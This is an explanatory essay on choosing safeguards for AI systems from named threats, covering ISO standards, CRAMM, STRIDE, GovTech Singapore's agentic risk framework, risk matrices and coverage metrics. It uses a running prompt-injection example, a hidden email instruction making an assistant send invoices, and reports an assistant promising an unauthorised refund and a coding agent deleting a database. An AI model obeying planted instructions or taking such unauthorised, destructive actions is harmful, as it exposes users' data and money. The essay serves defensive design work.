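# Risk-first design of AI controls: tracing each safeguard to a named threat, and what the method misses

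## Threats, risks and controls, and the two ways of choosing controls

In risk-first design, the people responsible for an AI system first list the ways it could cause or suffer harm, then choose safeguards against those harms. The usual alternative is to adopt a set of safeguards that other organisations already use, or that a regulator or customer expects, before analysing the particular system. Both methods came to AI from computer security, and two well-known international standards combine them.

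Security engineers, safety engineers and standards committees use the words "threat", "risk" and "control" in different senses, which causes confusion. To illustrate all three terms, suppose a small furniture shop gives its office manager an AI assistant, a program that uses a language model to read her email and can send replies in her name.

### The terms, on one example

A *threat* is a describable way in which harm could come about. It may start with an attack, as when a stranger sends the shop a message containing a hidden instruction to send over the last ten invoices, and the assistant obeys. (Security researchers call this prompt injection.) It may start with an error, as when two customers share a name and the assistant sends one of them the other's home address. Or it may lie in the system's own behaviour, as when a customer complains and the assistant promises a refund that nobody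 authorised. Designers need to know how the harm would start and what it would be, because they can't design a safeguard against a general topic such as "email security".

Safety engineers more often speak of a *hazard*, a standing condition that can lead to harm whether or not anyone intends it. In the shop, the hazard is that the assistant can send mail unsupervised and sent mail can't be recalled. This hazard exists even when nothing goes wrong, and all three threats depend on it.

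A *vulnerability* is a weakness that lets a threat succeed. Here, the weakness is that the language model receives the manager's instructions and the stranger's message as one stream of text and does not reliably separate the words it should obey from the words it should only read. This weakness does no harm by itself. If the assistant could not send messages, it could still give the manager a misleading summary, but it could not mail out her invoices.

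*Risk* adds two judgements to a threat: how likely it is, and how bad the result would be. The hidden instruction is the same threat in the furniture shop and in the divorce lawyer's office, but the lawyer's risk is much larger because her mailbox holds more damaging secrets and more people want them. Standards committees define the word more loosely. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), a national edition identical to the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", whether good or bad. A note to the planning clause lets each organisation adopt a definition from its own sector instead. As a result, many organisations keep a "risk register" that is more exactly a *threat register*, because its entries are threats with scores attached.

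A *control*, or safeguard, is a measure that makes a harm less likely, less severe, or easier to detect and repair. The shop could make the assistant wait for the manager's approval before it writes to a new address. It could let the assistant see only the last month of mail, so that a successful attack exposes less. It could also give the manager a list each evening of everything the assistant sent. Policies are controls too, such as a rule that only the manager may grant refunds. A measure still counts as a control if it fails. According to a note to the definition in ISO/IEC 42001, controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". An approval button that the manager presses without reading is still a control in this sense, so the number of controls an organisation has is weak evidence of how well it is protected.

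The *residual risk* is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. Even with the approval rule, the stranger can still ask for the invoices in a direct reply, since by then his address is no longer new. The manager may also tire of the prompts and approve everything. In *A qualitative risk analysis and management tool*, a practitioner's paper from about 2002, Yazar reports a wide consensus among security professionals that zero risk is unattainable, and adds that the last measures would often cost more than what they protect. Somebody therefore has to review the remaining risk and accept it.

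### Adopting a list, or deriving one

The shop can now choose its controls in either of two ways.

An organisation can use a *baseline*, a common set of controls that it adopts by convention or rule before analysing its own system. One example is Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. In the current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Information security management system — Requirements* (2022), the annex includes security policies, background checks and clear desks. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison* lists 93 controls in total, down from 114 in the 2013 edition.

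Or the shop can begin with its three threats and work out what would stop each of them. This is risk-first design.

The two ways of choosing controls can produce different controls. In the example of the stranger and the invoices, the harm can happen only if the assistant has access to both the stranger's text and the invoices at the same time. The shop can therefore decide that while the assistant is answering a message from outside, it can open only that conversation. The assistant can then no longer look up an old order for a customer, but a hidden instruction finds no invoices to send. Nobody would derive this control from Annex A, though it could be filed there afterwards under either access control or information transfer. Those entries require an organisation to have rules but do not specify what the rules should be.

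The customary list can also supply a control that the shop's own analysis misses. Under Annex A's entry on access rights, an organisation reviews those rights and removes them when they no longer apply. None of the shop's three threats covers what happens to the assistant when the manager leaves. If the shop keeps her mailbox open to receive customers' mail, the assistant may go on answering in her name for months. Applying the entry would lead the shop to switch off the assistant's access on her last day.

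Derivation could have produced that control too, if anyone in the shop had thought of the manager leaving. A customary list helps because it draws on other people, who have seen other accidents and thought of more threats. But it can include only what its committee knew when it last met, and committees are slow. ANSI counts 11 new controls in the 2022 edition, which came nine years after the previous one. Knowing how much a baseline reduces harm in practice requires evidence, however its controls were chosen.

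### CRAMM and threat modelling

The British government had a formal procedure for deriving controls in the 1980s. Its Central Computer and Telecommunications Agency (CCTA) created the CCTA Risk Analysis and Management Method (CRAMM), usually dated to 1987, though Yazar gives 1985. In the UK Parliament's *computer security* exchange of February 1990, Archie Hamilton, answering for the Ministry of Defence, said that the government expected departments to follow the agency's guidance for sensitive but unclassified systems, and that this guidance was based on risk analysis using structured methods such as CRAMM.

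A CRAMM review has three stages, which Yazar describes for version 4 of the software. The reviewer first interviews the people who own the data. They describe reasonable worst cases in which someone destroys the data, discloses it, alters it or makes it unavailable, and the reviewer converts their answers into a value from 1 to 10. Next, technical staff fill in questionnaires, which the software uses to rate the strength of each threat (five levels, from very low to very high) and the system's vulnerability to it (three levels). A fixed table converts the three ratings into a measure of risk from 1 to 7. In the last stage, the software compares that measure with its library of countermeasures, each rated on the same scale, and recommends the ones that match. The reviewer then compares the recommendations with the organisation's existing countermeasures to find any that are missing or excessive.

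Behind the table stands a simple formula:

Risk = Asset × Threat × Vulnerability

The formula is only a rough guide, since its inputs are scores on a scale and not measured quantities. But it shows that a countermeasure can reduce risk by lowering one of its factors. In Yazar's examples, a firewall or a locked door reduces the threat, a software patch reduces the vulnerability, and encryption reduces the value of the asset to whoever steals it.

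CRAMM's software, which ran on an office PC, had a "backtrack" function. A manager who wondered why she was paying for a countermeasure could use it to call up the threat, vulnerability and asset value that had led to it. This tracing is the central promise of risk-first design. But CRAMM never derived controls purely from risks. The lowest point on its risk scale stood for a baseline level of security, and its library, which held almost 4,000 countermeasures when Yazar wrote, was a customary list. The analysis determined which entries applied but could not produce a countermeasure that the library lacked.

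Yazar also reports that worst cases can be extremely unlikely, and that critics complained people could use them to misrepresent the risks. Yazar adds that the method included no detailed review of whether the countermeasures worked once in place.

Programmers developed a similar practice called *threat modelling*, which starts from the design of a piece of software, whereas CRAMM starts from an inventory of what an organisation owns. In the 1990s security engineers began to draw an attacker's goal as the root of a tree, with the possible ways of reaching it as the branches and leaves. In 1999 Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg at Microsoft produced STRIDE, a checklist named after the initials of six kinds of attack: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. A team draws a diagram of how data moves through the program, marks where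 it crosses from less trusted to more trusted parts, and asks which of the six attacks could happen at each crossing. In the furniture shop, "elevation of privilege" quickly leads the team to the hidden instruction, because a stranger's text acquires the manager's power to send mail. STRIDE helps much less with the unauthorised refund, because all six categories describe attacks and that case has no attacker.

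### The order of work in the ISO standards

ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001, which appeared in 2023 and applies the same scheme to AI, both put derivation and convention into a single procedure. In both standards it stands in clause 6.1.3, after a clause on assessing risks. Under ISO/IEC 27001 an organisation must:

1. select options for treating its risks (in Yazar's terms it can reduce a risk, accept it or transfer it to someone else, for instance an insurer);
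2. determine all the controls that those options need, which it may design itself or take "from any source";
3. compare these controls with Annex A and verify that it has omitted none that are necessary;
4. write a *statement of applicability*, which lists the necessary controls, the reason for including each, whether each is in place, and the reason for leaving out any control in Annex A;
5. draw up a plan for the treatment;
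6. have the people who own the risks approve the plan and accept the residual risk.

Suppose that the shop follows this procedure for the assistant alone. Part of its statement of applicability might look like this.

| Control | How the shop came to it | Reason | In place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| While answering outside mail, the assistant can open only that conversation | Derived from the threat of the hidden instruction | An injected instruction finds no invoices to send | Yes |
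| The manager approves every promise of a refund | Derived from the threat of the unauthorised promise | The assistant cannot commit the shop's money | Yes |
| The shop removes the assistant's access when its user leaves | Comparison with Annex A | The assistant would otherwise keep answering for someone who has gone | Not yet |
| Entry controls for secure areas | In Annex A; excluded | The assistant runs on a supplier's machines, and the shop has no secure areas | – |

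The procedure in ISO/IEC 42001 differs slightly from this one. It combines determining the controls and comparing them with the annex into one step, and it also requires the organisation to consider a second annex, which gives guidance on implementing the controls. "Designated management", rather than the owner of each risk, accepts the risks that remain. The standard also states the acceptable grounds for leaving a control out, which are that the risk assessment does not call for it and that outside requirements do not demand it. The mention of outside requirements implies that an organisation can include a control because a law demands it, even if its own analysis identified no threat that calls for it.

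The two standards also differ in which risks they cover. Under ISO/IEC 27001, an organisation looks for risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. The misdirected home address is such a risk, but the unauthorised refund hardly counts as one, since no information leaked or went missing. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation looks for anything that could affect its objectives for AI, and weighs the consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself, so the refund is covered.

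According to the introductions to both standards, the order of the requirements does not imply the order in which an organisation implements them, so the lettering of the steps does not prove that they must be done in that sequence. The wording of the comparison step does imply some order, because an organisation can only check its controls against Annex A once it has some controls to check. But it may take those controls "from any source", including Annex A. A firm can therefore open the annex first, copy whatever looks suitable, call the result its necessary controls, and then compare the annex with itself and find no omissions. Whether the firm has derived its controls from its risks depends on the reasons it gives in the statement of applicability, and on whether anyone questions them.

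Auditors are supposed to check an organisation's reasons for its choice of controls, as well as whether the controls are present. BARR Advisory's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* (2025) stresses that the controls in Annex A are not all mandatory, and describes an auditor as checking that the organisation has adopted the necessary ones, can justify the ones it left out, and has documented any it added. ISO/IEC 42001 gives the auditor slightly more information than ISO/IEC 27001 does. Under a note to its definition of the statement of applicability, all identified risks are "reflected" in the document together with the controls that address them, whereas clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 27001 requires a justification for each control but no list of risks beside it. However, a document could "reflect" the risks without pairing a particular control with a particular risk.

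Neither clause contains a method for getting from a described threat to a control that addresses it, although the rest depends on this step. "Determine all controls that are necessary" is nearly all the instruction there is, so the organisation has to work out the method itself.

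## From a threat register to a list of controls, step by step

The *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* (ARC) gives a method for the step that the ISO standards leave open. The Responsible AI team at GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, wrote it for AI *agents*, which are systems that take actions by themselves, such as searching the web or running code, to complete a task. ARC consists of a procedure and a ready-made threat register with recommended controls for every entry. The current version dates from December 2025. ARC is the fullest public example of risk-first design for AI because GovTech has also published the scores it gave to sample systems, so anyone can follow a threat from its entry to a control, or to the point where it is dropped.

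Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, think it would be unsustainable for an organisation to analyse every new agent from scratch. In their scheme, a central governance team maintains the register, and each development team works out which entries apply to its own agent. The central team therefore does most of the derivation once, and developers mainly select from the results, much as CRAMM's users selected from its library of countermeasures.

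### Building an entry

An ARC entry combines an element of the system, a failure mode and a hazard.

The *element* is where the trouble starts. It can be a component of the agent (the language model, its instructions, its tools or its memory) or a feature of the design (how several agents connect, who may access what, how the developers monitor the system). It can also be a *capability*, a kind of action the agent can take on its own. ARC lists 13 capabilities, including code execution, business transactions and internet search. Khoo and colleagues prefer capabilities to individual tools because many search tools do the same job, while a single connection to a code repository allows many different actions. A register organised by tool would have repeated entries and soon go out of date.

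The *failure mode* is how the element goes wrong: the agent fails by itself, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. The *hazard* is the resulting harm, classified under nine headings such as data, identity and access, and misrepresentation. Safety engineers use "hazard" in a different sense. Khoo and colleagues call the finished entry a risk, but it is only a threat until someone scores it.

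The first example is entry 34 in the register, prompt injection via malicious websites. It starts from the agent's internet search capability. A website's owner can plant text that the agent reads as an instruction, so the failure mode is external manipulation. The agent might then do almost anything within its power, so all nine hazards apply.

The second entry comes from the furniture shop, where the assistant promised a customer a refund that nobody had authorised. GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* classifies a system's ability to send emails to other people by itself as "official communication". Nobody attacked the assistant, so the failure mode is agent failure. Unlike STRIDE, ARC covers harms without an attacker. The hazard is misrepresentation, because the assistant told the customer something false about what the shop will do. The register also includes this risk as entry 31,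 on inaccurate promises in official communications.

Twenty elements, three failure modes and nine hazards give 540 possible combinations, and the register has 46 entries. Some combinations make no sense, and Khoo and colleagues give the example of a tool malfunction in the agent's instructions. Of the rest, they suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support.

The grid helps people think of threats, but someone still has to notice each threat and describe it neither too broadly nor too narrowly. The register has separate entries for prompt injection through websites, through content on a computer screen, and through files and data. It has none for incoming email, which is how the stranger attacked the furniture shop. The shop could broaden the entry on files and data to include email, or write a new one.

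### From an entry to its controls

GovTech Singapore's *Controls for agentic systems* lists four questions for finding controls: how can the team restrict what the agent can reach, block the attack, make a failure easier to detect, and deter people from probing the system?

For the hidden instruction in the shop's mail, the question about reach leads to the rule that the assistant can open only one conversation while it answers outside mail. The question about blocking leads to a filter that scans messages for planted instructions, and the question about detection leads to the manager's evening list of sent mail. Deterrence helps little, because anyone can email the shop. The questions narrow the search but don't show which control works, so GovTech refers teams to the research literature on AI safety and security.

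The central team then gives each control a level:

- Level 0, "cardinal": the developers must adopt it as it stands.
- Level 1, "standard": they adopt it or adapt it sensibly.
- Level 2, "best practice": it is good to consider, especially for a high-risk system.

For malicious websites, GovTech Singapore recommends two controls at level 0. The agent should get its results from a structured search service instead of copying whole web pages, and a filter should check incoming text for injection attempts. At level 1, the agent should favour results from well-known, reliable sites.

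Level 1 controls leave the details to the organisation. For example, one requires human approval before high-impact actions, so the organisation has to define "high-impact". In an example from GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams*, managers at a large firm approve any transaction above $1,000 and any change to more than 100 records, and directors approve transactions above $10,000.

The levels are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Logging all of the language model's inputs and outputs is a level 0 control, meant to be adopted as it stands. Yet the same guidance for governance teams includes a reduced version for small organisations, with plain log files and a weekly manual review. GovTech also recommends a comply-or-explain approach, in which developers may depart from a control if they give a reason. That seems sensible for a small firm, but an outsider who hears that an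 agent "has all the cardinal controls" should ask which version of them it has.

GovTech requires every control, even a general hygiene measure, to map to at least one entry in the register. But the register may include threats without controls, so that the organisation has a record of those nobody yet knows how to address. The developers then decide whether they can accept such a threat. ARC leaves what counts as addressing a threat mostly to the judgement of whoever matches the controls to the threats.

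### Scoring, and two invented agents

To decide which entries need controls, a team first scores each entry that fits its agent from 1 to 5 for impact and 1 to 5 for likelihood. GovTech Singapore advises each organisation to adjust the scores to its own circumstances, and defines them roughly as follows.

| Score | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Loss above $1 million, irreversible harm to people, or criminal liability | Almost certain; happens regularly in similar systems |
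| 4 | Loss of $100,000 to $1 million, or some reversible harm to people | Likely; people have observed it in comparable systems |
| 3 | Loss of $10,000 to $100,000, or temporary inconvenience and stress | May happen under certain circumstances |
| 2 | Loss below $10,000 and no harm to people | Unlikely; needs specific conditions or insider knowledge |
| 1 | Little or no consequence | Rare; needs a highly unlikely combination of factors |

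The organisation also sets a *relevance threshold*, the minimum scores at which an entry requires controls. According to *ARCvisor* (2025), a preprint on a tool for applying the framework, this is meant to allow lighter oversight of systems that can do little or whose failures would matter little.

Khoo and colleagues illustrate the procedure on Researcher, a hypothetical agent that clarifies the scope of a user's question, makes a plan, searches the web and writes a report. It has three of the capabilities (planning, conversation in natural language, and internet search). The risks tied to these capabilities, plus the component and design entries that concern every agent, come to 38.

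The team scores each of the 38 entries. Prompt injection via malicious websites gets 4 for impact, because a manipulated agent could cause harm outside the system and damage the company's reputation. It gets 5 for likelihood, because such attacks have succeeded in real cases and the attacker needs no access to the system. The imaginary company requires at least 3 for impact and at least 4 for likelihood, so this entry passes. Ten of the 38 pass. The register lists 17 controls for those ten, all of which the team must adopt or adapt.

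In the contrasting example, a coding agent called Vibe Coder builds simple web applications for people who can't program and puts them in a staging environment, where users test them before any public release. It has seven capabilities, and 48 risks apply. Its company is more cautious and sets both thresholds at 3, which leaves 25 relevant risks. One is that the agent overwrites or deletes a database. The team scores the impact at only 3, since the application never leaves the staging environment, and the likelihood at 4, since a coding tool from Replit had already done this. Khoo and colleagues give no exact number of controls for the coding agent but say it is much higher.

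These examples are stylised, with agents, companies and scores invented for the paper. Nobody has built Researcher with its 17 controls to find out how often it still goes wrong. The paper lists the lack of empirical evaluation among the framework's gaps.

The counts also come from an older register than the one now in use. GovTech Singapore's *Interactive Risk Register* and the register in the paper's appendix both have 46 risks and 88 controls. But two of Researcher's ten relevant risks are numbered 53 and 54, so the counts of 38, 10 and 17 apparently refer to a register with at least 54 entries. The version that Khoo and colleagues published at a conference in 2026 repeats these counts. Another figure in circulation, 108 controls, comes from the online copy in LatticeFlow's *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* and equals the number of risk-control pairings. Human approval for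 high-impact actions, for example, appears under five risks.

Some of those pairings look like clerical slips. For cascading errors, in which one agent passes a mistake to the next, the register recommends encrypting the messages between agents, which keeps eavesdroppers out but does nothing to stop a mistake from spreading. A "circuit breaker", which cuts off an agent that keeps failing, would help more, but the register lists it under the neighbouring entry, on attackers who intercept messages. Of these two risks, only cascading errors pass the thresholds for Researcher, so a team that simply looked up its controls would get the encryption and miss the circuit breaker.

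### How much depends on the scorer

In an appendix, Khoo and colleagues score Researcher against the current register. They make 28 assessments, and nine pass.

The choice of thresholds hardly affects this result. If the company adopted the coding agent's stricter policy and lowered the likelihood threshold from 4 to 3, the same nine entries would pass, because the only entry with a likelihood of exactly 3 has an impact of 2. The result depends mainly on the likelihood scores, almost all of which are 1, 2, 4 or 5. The reproduction of copyrighted text, for instance, got 3 for impact and 2 for likelihood. A scorer who thought it likely would have put it on the list under either policy.

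A less obvious problem is that the scorers sometimes counted existing controls. They gave the use of an untrusted language model a likelihood of 1 because the agent uses models from trusted providers. They also gave a 1 to untrusted text in the system's instructions, because the agent encloses such text in delimiters, which mark it off from instructions. Both safeguards are level 0 controls in the register. In these cases the control lowers the score enough to remove the risk, so the control never reaches the list of things the team must do. A new engineer could later remove the delimiters to simplify the code without violating anything on that list.

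An organisation could avoid this by requiring level 0 controls whatever the scores. Khoo and colleagues may intend something like it, since they write that the component and design entries guarantee minimum standards of hygiene for every agent. In their example, however, the team looks up controls only for risks that pass, and just three of the 18 assessments of component and design entries do. Scoring each threat twice would be cleaner. The first score, given as if no controls existed, would determine which threats need controls. The second, given with the controls in place, would be the residual risk.

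GovTech also applied the procedure to a real system its staff had built, an agent that checks factual claims against the web and an internal database. According to GovTech Singapore's guidance for developers, the team scored 35 risks and kept six, all scoring at least 4 for both impact and likelihood. It dropped the risk that one stage would trust and magnify another's early mistake, which scored 3 for impact and 2 for likelihood. In the last step, the team asked what could still go wrong with the controls in place and named three main residual risks. One was "cascading hallucination", where an early falsehood spreads through the later checks, which is close to the risk the team had dropped two steps before. The team planned to collect user feedback to catch it.

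The final review fixed the omission here, but GovTech provides no template for that review because it considers residual risk too dependent on the particular system. The review also has to catch threats that arise only when two capabilities act together, since ARC has no separate step for them.

### What the thresholds drop

The researcher's company keeps a risk only if its impact and likelihood are both high enough. It would drop a risk that scores 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood, but keep one that scores 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. On GovTech's scales, that means ignoring a loss of more than $1 million that may well happen and dealing with a loss of perhaps $30,000 that probably will.

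GovTech doesn't attach percentages to its likelihood scores, but other governments have published some. Queensland Government's *ICT Risk matrix* puts "possible" at 26–50% and "likely" at 51–75%. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of at least $260,000 ($1 million × 26%) for the dropped risk and at most $75,000 ($100,000 × 75%) for the one that stays. So on these scales, the rule drops the risk with the larger expected loss in every such pair.

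GovTech Singapore's sample rules partly deal with this. The table shows which of four pairs of scores (impact first) would pass under each sample rule, Researcher's thresholds, and the fact-checking agent's rule. For that agent, the team multiplied the two scores and kept results above 9.

| Rule | 5 and 3 | 5 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher: impact at least 3 and likelihood at least 4 | dropped | dropped | kept | dropped |
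| "Conservative": both at least 3, or impact at least 4 | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| "Moderate": both at least 3 | kept | dropped | kept | kept |
| "Aggressive": impact at least 4 and likelihood at least 3, or impact 5 | kept | kept | dropped | dropped |
| Fact-checking agent: product above 9 | kept | kept | kept | dropped |

The conservative rule is for fields such as healthcare and finance, and the aggressive one is for start-ups and internal tools. Both keep any risk with an impact of 5, however unlikely, but the moderate rule has no such clause. An online shop that follows the moderate rule would ignore an unlikely catastrophe that a start-up, supposedly more tolerant of risk, would have to deal with. I can see no reason for this, and the most likely explanation is an oversight.

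### Cox's objection to risk matrices

A *risk matrix* is a grid with likelihood along one side, impact along the other, and a priority in each cell. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that these grids can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher. When the more likely threats are also the milder ones, choosing by the matrix can be worse than choosing at random.

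A matrix with four cells is enough to show how. Let likelihood and loss each run from 0 to 1, with a dividing line at 0.5. A threat has high priority if both numbers are above the line, low priority if both are below it, and medium priority otherwise. Now suppose that an organisation's threats all satisfy

likelihood + loss = 0.75

so that the likelier a threat is, the less it costs. A threat with likelihood 0.65 and loss 0.10 gets medium priority, and its expected loss is 0.065. A threat with likelihood 0.40 and loss 0.35 gets low priority, although its expected loss is 0.14, more than twice as much. The same reversal affects every such pair. Along this line, all the low-priority threats have an expected loss above 0.125 and all the medium-priority ones have an expected loss below it. A manager who dealt with the medium ones first would have the order exactly backwards, and she would do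 better to toss a coin.

Real threats don't line up so neatly, but small mishaps are usually more common than disasters. On GovTech's impact scale, each step from score 2 upwards stands for about ten times as much money, while a step from "possible" to "likely" in Queensland's bands less than triples the probability. A team that multiplies the impact and likelihood scores, or sets the same threshold for both, wrongly treats these steps as equal.

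A rough risk matrix may be enough to sort threats into those that need work now and those that can wait. GovTech Singapore defends the five-point scale as detailed enough to be useful without causing "analysis paralysis". Hardly anyone has reliable failure rates for a kind of agent that came into use last year, so a team that wrote "24%" instead of "unlikely" would often still be guessing. GovTech also advises governance teams to test their thresholds on two or three real systems and adjust them if they miss critical risks or flag too many trivial ones.

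Cox did not call for a ban either. He concluded that people should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them. I think the reply successfully defends rough scales, but not the rule that both scores must be high. An organisation can keep the scales and add a clause that any risk with an impact of 4 or 5 gets attention. For Researcher, this clause would add nothing to the nine relevant risks, so it would create no extra work for that company. Trial runs are a weaker safeguard, because a team will notice that its thresholds missed a critical risk only if it can recognise that risk some other way.

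### Keeping only what research or past cases support

The suggestion to keep only risks supported by research or industry cases is useful because a committee considering 540 combinations could otherwise fill the register with invented risks, and developers would soon stop reading it. Requiring evidence also gives the governance team a polite way to reject a risk that worries a colleague but has no support.

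But the rule favours threats that have already caused harm. Replit's tool wiped a company's database in July 2025. A governance team that met a month earlier could not have cited that case, although coding agents with database access could already delete databases. Counting academic research as well as accidents partly corrects this bias, because researchers often demonstrate an attack before any criminal uses it, but somebody must still have thought the threat worth studying.

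Past cases also affect the scoring. GovTech defines a likelihood score of 4 partly by whether people have observed the failure in comparable systems, and 4 is the threshold at Researcher's company. In the appendix, Khoo and colleagues gave reproducing copyrighted text only a 2, partly because nobody had demonstrated it for agents that summarise many web pages. They gave leaking personal information a 3 for a similar reason. A threat without precedent may therefore be left out of the register, or may be included but score below the threshold for the same reason.

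GovTech Singapore did not always rely on precedent, and its reasoning was better where it didn't. It notes that no academic paper has systematically demonstrated research agents producing controversial content, but it still scored the likelihood at 4 because it is easy to make such an agent do it. A team can often judge how easily a failure could happen before it has happened. GovTech Singapore also encourages developers to add their own risks by imagining the worst that could follow if a capability malfunctioned or someone misused it. The register already includes threats that have no known control, and an organisation could also include threats that have no known precedent, with a note that the evidence is still missing.

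## What it means for a control to answer a threat

ARC's register presents each pairing of a control with a threat the same way whether or not the control helps, so a reader could easily miss that encryption does not address cascading errors.

A *trace link* is a recorded claim that a given control reduces a given threat. It implies that the control acts on a cause or a consequence of the threat, that it is in place, and that it works well enough. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true, so each needs its own evidence.

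### The three claims

Someone argues for the first claim by describing how the harm would unfold and pointing to the step that the control changes. In the furniture shop, a hidden instruction causes harm when the assistant opens the invoices, and the rule that the assistant can open only one conversation blocks that step. The manager's evening list of sent mail helps her deal with the consequences. The invoices have gone by the time she reads it, but she can warn her customers the same night. Encryption does not answer cascading errors, however well it works, because it changes no step in how they unfold.

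The argument is easier to make when the threat is narrow. *Threats & Controls*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), recommends tying each threat to a specific factor "such as a capability, location, or action". An organisation can then drop a control once the factor behind it is gone. For example, if the shop removed the assistant's ability to send mail, the manager could stop reading the evening list.

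The evidence for the second claim is anything that shows the control running on this system today, such as a setting or a log. In the shop's statement of applicability, the rule about removing a departing user's access was marked "not yet", so that link was only a plan.

The third claim calls for a test and a pass mark. The shop could send its assistant fifty messages with planted instructions and count how many get an invoice out. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, requires staff to identify a way to measure how well each safeguard works and set the result it has to reach. The right pass mark depends on the control and the harm. An evening list that misses one bad email in ten is still useful, but a limit that fails one time in ten is a poor defence against a stranger who can send ten messages.

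### The table of threats and controls

An organisation can put all its links in a table, with a row for each threat and a column for each control. If the evening list shows only recipients' names and attachments, the shop's table might look like this.

| Threat | One conversation at a time | Manager approves refunds | Evening list of sent mail | New password every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction sends out invoices | In place, tested | – | In place, no test | – |
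| Customer's address goes to a namesake | – | – | – | – |
| Assistant promises an unauthorised refund | – | In place, no test | – | – |

The second row is empty, so no control answers that threat. The evening list doesn't help because both customers have the same name, and the one-conversation rule doesn't help because the mistake happens when the manager herself asks the assistant to write to a customer. The shop must find a control or accept the risk.

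The last column is empty too, so either the yearly password change is a waste of time or the register lacks a threat. Here the register lacks one, since somebody could guess the manager's password and read everything the assistant can read.

Adding a threat to explain an existing control is legitimate, but it can also make any control look justified. OpenSSF recommends starting with what a technology can do, then identifying threats, then developing controls. It also admits that organisations often write the controls first, from experience, and later "backfill threats" to justify them. A backfilled link may well be true, but its author has usually asked only whether the control does something about the threat. If the shop had started from the guessed password, it might have chosen a second login step, such as a code sent to the manager's phone, which protects her even after someone learns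 the password.

The table also shows two links without a test. The manager might be approving refunds without reading them, and nobody would know.

A computer can find the empty rows, the empty columns and the missing tests more easily than a link whose first claim is false, because a false link still fills its cell.

### Coverage

The usual summary of such a table is its *coverage*:

Coverage = listed threats with at least one linked control ÷ all listed threats

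The shop has linked controls to two of its three threats, so its coverage is 67%. It could reach 100% either by finding a control for the misdirected address or by deleting that threat's row.

Coverage includes only the threats listed in the register. Beyer (2026), in *TRACE*, a threat modelling method from the security firm Oak Security, warns that modelling the software but not the people operating it gives "a false sense of coverage". Under TRACE, every important threat should therefore also be traceable to a source, an assumption or a part of the modelled organisation, so that a reviewer can see why it is on the list.

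Even against listed threats, a system with a control for each one can be poorly protected. Suppose the shop could put a yearly figure on each threat and had chosen the cheapest control for two of them. The figures are invented.

| Threat | Expected loss | Linked control | Share prevented | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | $20,000 | A line telling the assistant to ignore instructions in mail | 10% | $18,000 |
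| Address to a namesake | $2,000 | A line telling the assistant to check names | 5% | $1,900 |
| Unauthorised refund | $3,000 | Manager approves refunds | 90% | $300 |
| **All three** | **$25,000** | **Coverage: 100%** | **19%** | **$20,200** |

A second shop with the same threats has only the one-conversation rule, which prevents 95% of the loss from hidden instructions. Its coverage is 33%, but its remaining loss is $6,000. Anyone comparing the two shops by coverage would choose the first, even though its remaining loss is larger.

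One remedy is to grade the links between controls and threats. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) score each control from 0 to 3 based on evidence in a project's files, such as its configuration and security scans. They then use MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and measures against them, to rate how feasible each attack remains, also from 0 to 3.

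They tried this on five open-source projects, recalculating each project's results as if a chosen group of controls had the top score. A combined index of feasibility and impact fell from 198 to 184 for KServe, which runs machine-learning models on servers, and from 324 to 266 for Cassava Example. In KServe, the number of attacks in the lowest feasibility band rose from 2 to 9. But the worst-case risk didn't change, because the group didn't include the controls that would have stopped the most feasible attacks. An attacker who can choose among techniques will care much more about the worst case than the total.

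The grades improve on a yes-or-no answer, but they don't measure protection either. Huang and colleagues stress that their scores are not probabilities and don't predict how often attacks will happen. A person also decides which controls count towards each of the catalogue's countermeasures, so the first claim in every link still depends on judgement.

### A security product and the Cyber Resilience Act

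Clone Systems, a company in Cyprus, has published the links between threats and controls for a real product. *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes how six of its engineers prepared for the Act, which requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to assess security risks, deal with vulnerabilities and document what they have done. The reporting duties apply from September 2026 and the main security requirements from December 2027.

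SEUXDR is a product that watches customers' computers for signs of intrusion. A language model reads the alerts and chooses a response, which software on the affected computer then carries out. A bad choice can therefore do damage on a customer's computer.

The engineers divided the product into four components and looked for threats with three established methods, one of which was STRIDE. None of the three covered threats specific to the language model, such as unsafe actions it takes on its own. The engineers took those from the AI section of the Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of controls, so they partly reversed the risk-first order for the AI component. It is unsurprising that every threat taken from a catalogue of controls has a matching control.

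The team ended up with 30 risks, 12 of them critical and 14 high. It selected 65 controls, 55 from a baseline of 132 in its tracking software and ten from the AI catalogue. These addressed 27 (64%) of the 42 objectives into which the software divides the Act, but a company could meet a legal objective without addressing its own worst threat. The software's map of the whole scheme has 1,775 connections between assets, risks, controls, policies and objectives, and six people are unlikely to have justified each one separately.

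The thread for the language model runs as follows.

| Step | What the team recorded |
|---|---|
| Component | The language model that chooses responses |
| Risk | Number 102, "emergent properties" of AI and autonomous technologies; critical |
| Controls | AI governance, risk mapping and internal controls; approval of privileged actions; tracking of changes to the response playbooks |
| Policies | Risk management, change management, information security |
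| Objective | Minimise the product's negative impact |
| Evidence | Logs of the AI's decisions, records of human approval, a test report for the kill switch, a playbook for undoing actions |

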